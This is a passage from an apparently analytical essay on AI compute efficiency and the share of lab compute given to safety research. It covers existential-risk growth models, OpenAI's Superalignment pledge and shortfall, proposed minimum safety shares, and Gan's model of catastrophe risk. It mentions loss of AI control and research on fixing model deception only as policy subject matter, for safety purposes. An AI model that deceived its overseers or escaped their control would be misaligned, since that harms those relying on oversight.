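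Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen if it isn't. Suppose technology adds to the risk, while separate safety measures improve on their own schedule:

δ = A · x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If k is 0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5 and the safety measures keep to their schedule, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

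The result also weakens if the danger comes from developing new technology instead of living with what already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the risk at any moment proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the risk depends on the speed of progress. Without any change in policy, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1 and leaves it the same if ζ equals 1, just as pulling the trigger sooner in Russian roulette doesn't change the odds. With a good policy response, faster progress may also reduce risk when ζ is somewhat above 1.

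In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the best speed can be finite when running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. So the argument supports some progress over none, but doesn't show that AI should advance faster than it does now.

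Growiec and Prettner reach a gloomier result for advanced AI in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction. In one version of their model, that risk is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises at a constant rate as consumption grows exponentially. If the risk starts at zero, doubling the growth rate cuts the median time to extinction by about 29%. Extinction is eventually certain at either growth rate, because nothing in this version reduces the risk.

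Efficiency gains in AI are far from a balanced acceleration, because they speed up work limited by chips but not the passing of laws. The discussion of a 2019 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, includes Yudkowsky's argument that extra computing power helps people build unsafe AI more than safe AI, and that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people. If he is right, cheaper compute is close to the case in which technology speeds up while safety work continues at the same pace. The economists' defence would apply better to a danger that already exists and that cheap experiments could reduce, such as criminals' misuse of open-weight models.

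## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and the division of a laboratory's compute

An efficiency gain makes all of a company's chips more useful, and the company then decides which teams get the benefit. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a large amount of compute to safety research. Less than a year later it closed the team responsible for that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received the compute it was promised.

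### What OpenAI promised

The new team, called Superalignment, had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company expected many other teams to contribute, so their compute might also have counted towards the 20%.

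The words "secured to date" fix the amount of compute pledged. Suppose OpenAI's capacity doubled every year after July 2023. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years, safety's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, averaging about 5% of OpenAI's total compute over the period. If it meant a fifth of one year's capacity spread over four years, the average would be 1.3%. Efficiency gains would allow more experiments on the promised chips, but also on all of OpenAI's other chips.

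A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that OpenAI had never set a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, and the team apparently didn't know which was right.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had a much smaller allocation in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, spare capacity for projects that came up between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published its work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem Anthropic's agents later took up, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

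Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute had got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, who then returned as chief executive. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning.

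In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman, which Semafor summarised in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the investigation found that the team had received only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

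Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. But the sources' accounts agree with Leike's public statement, and a plan to deliver most of the compute later would not easily explain why OpenAI refused the flex requests. The refusals also matter for efficiency gains, which create the same kind of spare capacity, because at OpenAI having spare capacity was not enough to get it to the safety team.

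### Proposals for a minimum share

Others have proposed shares that companies would have to meet. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If research takes 55% of a company's compute, as Gan assumes, a third of that is about 18% of the total.

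*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further by suggesting that the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to answer outside customers' queries and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits, which would help the researchers who now queue for free clusters.

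The government would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. Another of the group's options would limit automated engineering directly by letting companies use an AI model in their AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a conditional version. The government would first define when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, counts efforts to make society more resilient as safety work. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't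 certain that the benefits of slowing AI in this way outweigh the drawbacks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety.

### The neutrality argument

Suppose a company gives a share s of its effective compute to safety research and a share x to capability research. If an efficiency gain multiplies all the company's effective compute by g, both kinds of research get g times as much, and the ratio between them is still s/x. People who think efficiency is neutral for safety conclude that such a gain does not change safety research's position relative to capability research.

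The ratio is unchanged, but the conclusion also requires that safety research respond to extra compute in the same way as capability research and that no part of safety research depend on time alone. It also requires the company to keep dividing its compute in the same proportions, although a gain gives it an opportunity to change them.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 that can test these conditions. It divides a laboratory's compute between capability research, safety research and customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At the starting shares, this period lasts 18 months.

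Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the period, at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(x · K)

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months. The function φ(F) measures how productive research is with help from a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. The pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles it.

Since K doubles every six months, √K doubles every twelve. The research a laboratory has accumulated by month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At month 18, this equals 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83, the amount the laboratory needs to finish.

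Now suppose an efficiency gain doubles effective compute at the start, and the laboratory keeps its shares the same. Research goes √2 times as fast, so the laboratory finishes when

√2 · (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

Dividing by √2 and adding 1 gives 2^(t/12) = 2.29, so t = 12 · log₂(2.29), or about 14.4 months. The gain ends the period 3.6 months earlier. The date-shift formula would give six months at this rate of growth, because it assumes that a laboratory has a capability as soon as it has enough effective compute, whereas in Gan's model the laboratory still has to do the research.

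Alternatively, the laboratory could keep its original dates. For that, the pace has to stay the same:

√(x · 2K) = √(0.5 · K)

This gives x = 0.25. Capability research needs only half its old share, which frees 25 percentage points. If all of that goes to safety research, its share rises from 5% to 30%, and with the efficiency gain it has twelve times as much effective compute as before. Customers keep their 45% and get twice as much out of it.

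So the same doubling can either shorten the period by a fifth or multiply safety compute by twelve, and the efficiency gain doesn't determine which.

### Whether the share or the amount counts

To find out what this does to risk, we need to know how safety research learns. Gan assumes that it adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05))

Each gain of ln(2), or about 0.69, in knowledge halves all later risk. When safety research receives 5% of compute, the laboratory gains knowledge at a rate σ of 0.086 a month, so halving the risk takes about eight months. Half of the learning at that share, such as lessons from observing deployed models, needs no dedicated compute. The rest grows with the square root of safety's share of compute.

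On these assumptions, the neutrality argument fails because the formula depends on the share of compute, s, and not on total compute, K. A laboratory that doubles its effective compute and keeps 5% for safety gains safety knowledge no faster than before. Because it also finishes 3.6 months earlier, it ends with 20% less safety knowledge.

Gan also considers a variant in which the amount of compute matters, so that the half of safety learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the compute safety receives. Safety and capability research then respond to compute in the same way. After the doubling, safety experiments produce √2 times as much knowledge a month, and when capability research reaches each level, they have produced exactly as much knowledge as before. The neutrality argument is exactly right for this half of safety research. The other half depends only on time and still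 loses 3.6 months.

At the starting shares, the laboratory in Gan's scenario has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. He published the first row of the table below, and the other two rows follow from his equations. The columns start at different levels because, in the second variant, safety research benefits from the growth of compute during the 18 months.

| Chance of catastrophe | Only the share counts | The amount counts |
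|---|---|---|
| No efficiency gain | 75% | 59% |
| Compute doubles, shares stay the same | 82% | 61% |
| Compute doubles, dates stay the same, 25 points go to safety | 41% | 9% |

If the division of compute stays fixed, the doubling raises the risk by seven points if the risk depends only on safety research's share, and by two if it depends on the amount. The increase would be larger, but half of the risk in Gan's scenario builds up over the months spent at a dangerous level of capability, and a faster laboratory spends fewer months there.

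In the first column, risk rises with efficiency, but the laboratory could prevent the increase by moving four percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, making the split 46% and 9%. The risk would then stay at about 75%, and the laboratory would still finish in under 15 months, giving up about a tenth of the time it gained.

Which column is closer to reality probably depends on the experiment. Anthropic's agents tested fixes for deception on models of fixed size, where doubling the compute doubles the number of tests, so the total amount of safety compute matters. If a failure appears only in models near the frontier, safety experiments have to grow with the frontier model, and the number a laboratory can run depends on safety's share of its compute. Gan's main assumption therefore fits the hardest safety problems better than the ones researchers have already learned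 to test with little compute.

The comparison between fixed shares and fixed dates is more useful than any of these percentages, none of which is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set σ to match that group's guess that a careful regime could cut the risk to 40%. He interprets that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. He chose the starting shares himself.

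### Who should give up compute for safety

Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from if there is no windfall. A regulator can take it from customers, who then get fewer or slower answers, or from capability research, which then takes longer. Slower research gives safety work more time, but customers also wait longer for better models. Gan measures both options by the services customers lose, so the two can be compared.

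His main case allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute is taken from customer services at a constant rate, safety's share can rise to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Taking the same total amount early lowers the chance to 51%. In that case, the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

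Devoting compute to safety research early works well because the knowledge gained reduces all later risk, and because customers lose less when compute is taken from them while models are still weak. Gan also assumes that safety researchers learn as much from a given share of compute at the beginning as at the end, when that share represents many more chips. This assumption adds to the advantage of starting early, but if learning depends on the amount of compute instead, that part of the advantage disappears.

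Whether capability research should also give up compute for safety depends mainly on what happens to its chips once it has finished. If they can serve customers immediately, customers' share jumps to 95%. Customers then lose a lot of compute for every month that capability research is delayed, and they lose less by giving some of their own share to safety. If the chips can't serve customers, perhaps because the company built them into training clusters, customers lose much less from delay. The best constant split then cuts capability research to 41%, and the risk falls to 55%. In the main case, the answer changes when customers' share after completion is about 63.5%.

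Other assumptions can also reverse the answer. Even if customers could use all its chips, capability research becomes the better source of compute when the permitted loss of services exceeds about 30%, when research starts with more than 64% of compute, or when its pace responds only weakly to compute. The answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers, and Gan describes the rate he uses as a choice.

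Gan calculates from Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement, which the company filed before selling shares to the public, that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That is above 64%, so by his rule extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone might be below the limit. The same calculation for all of 2025 gives at least 62%, just under the limit.

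An efficiency gain eases this conflict. If efficiency doubled, the laboratory could stay on schedule with 25% of its compute and give customers the same effective compute with 22.5%. The remaining 52.5% could go to safety without leaving anyone worse off than before, though they would forgo improvements that the gain could have brought them. Laboratories don't seem to use their savings this way, and they have commercial reasons not to.

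### What happens to the savings

Cheaper inference can increase the amount of compute that inference uses. Economists call this a rebound. Suppose the compute needed per token falls, the company passes the saving on to customers, and demand has a price elasticity of e, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises use by e%. If c is the new compute per token as a fraction of the old, total inference compute changes by a factor of

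c^(1 − e)

If the elasticity e is 0.5, halving the compute per token cuts total use to 71% of its earlier level. If e is exactly 1, customers use twice as many tokens and no chips become free. If e is 1.1, total use rises by 7%. Gan cites estimates of short-run elasticity for language models of just above 1, and says the response may be larger in the long run. If those estimates are right, more efficient inference by itself frees no chips for research, including safety research.

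The rebound is smaller if the company does not cut its prices, and its managers can then decide where the freed chips go. OpenAI's reported saving on guest users could have freed chips in this way, since guests pay nothing. But there is usually other demand for those chips. Anthropic says in its registration statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and it describes its compute as one pool that it can direct to research, customers or internal work.

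Efficiency gains have not reduced companies' spending on compute. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as in the same quarter of 2025, according to figures Gan takes from the filing. Companies can still buy more chips because others own most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If the largest developers come to use most of the supply, they will depend on new chip production for further growth, and efficiency gains will become more valuable to them.

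A laboratory that keeps its old dates also risks falling behind its competitors. If two laboratories both double their efficiency and only one uses the gain for safety, the other finishes 3.6 months earlier. By the same formula, the gap would reach 12 months if both laboratories' efficiency rose about 19-fold. Gan's regulator allows a delay of up to 12 months, on the grounds that a rival would need about that long to catch up. So a company with a one-year lead could use several doublings for safety without being overtaken, while a company whose rival is a month or two behind may feel unable to use even one.

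Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and uses compute for research even though customers want more than it can sell them. Gan concludes that the company probably values research compute above the revenue those chips would earn, partly because research keeps it ahead of competitors. He models only one laboratory, however, so he doesn't show how a rival would respond.

A minimum share that binds every company removes part of this problem, because no company falls behind by obeying it. But it doesn't stop efficiency gains from speeding up capability research. The AI Futures Project's split gives capability research 5% of compute, and the group assumes that published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. In Gan's model, a laboratory with 10% for capability research would take about 28 months to get through the dangerous period. One doubling of efficiency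 would cut that to about 23.5 months. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure capabilities and adjust the minimums as they go, and efficiency gains alone would make that necessary. Even its strictest option, in which companies may only serve outside customers, wouldn't prevent human engineers from making inference more efficient.

### Telling safety work from capability work

A minimum share of compute for safety research is enforceable only if somebody can tell which work counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find this very hard. Companies know more about their research than regulators do, and most projects probably contribute to both safety and capabilities. RLHF was an early example of work that contributed to both.

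The group proposes requiring companies to publish the results of research done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors with extensive access could approve exceptions, for example to protect the design of a model. But the most useful safety experiments often run on the company's own production code, which it doesn't want to reveal, so strict publication rules might push safety researchers towards less relevant systems. Auditors could instead check that the work concerned safety, estimate how much its findings would improve the company's frontier models, and adjust the minimum for safety compute accordingly.

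Even genuine safety research can speed up capabilities. In one of Gan's variants, a unit of safety compute advances capabilities one-fifth as much as a unit of compute spent on capability research. If the laboratory doubled its efficiency and moved 25 percentage points of its compute to safety, it would then finish in about 17 months instead of the original 18. Gan also examines how much risk a regulator adds by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. In his main case, uncertainty about how productive safety research is adds almost no risk, but uncertainty about spillovers to capabilities can add nearly six percentage points, because spillovers change how much compute the regulator can assign to safety.

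Outsiders can't currently check how any company divides its compute. Counting published papers overstates safety's share of research because, as a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out, laboratories rarely publish work that improves their frontier models. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but the figure covers one week in 2026 and relies on staff labelling the work as best they could. According to its registration statement, the company plans its compute as a total and doesn't assess it "by individual workload". An auditor who wanted to know where the compute saved by a faster kernel had gone would first have to ask Anthropic to start tracking compute by workload.
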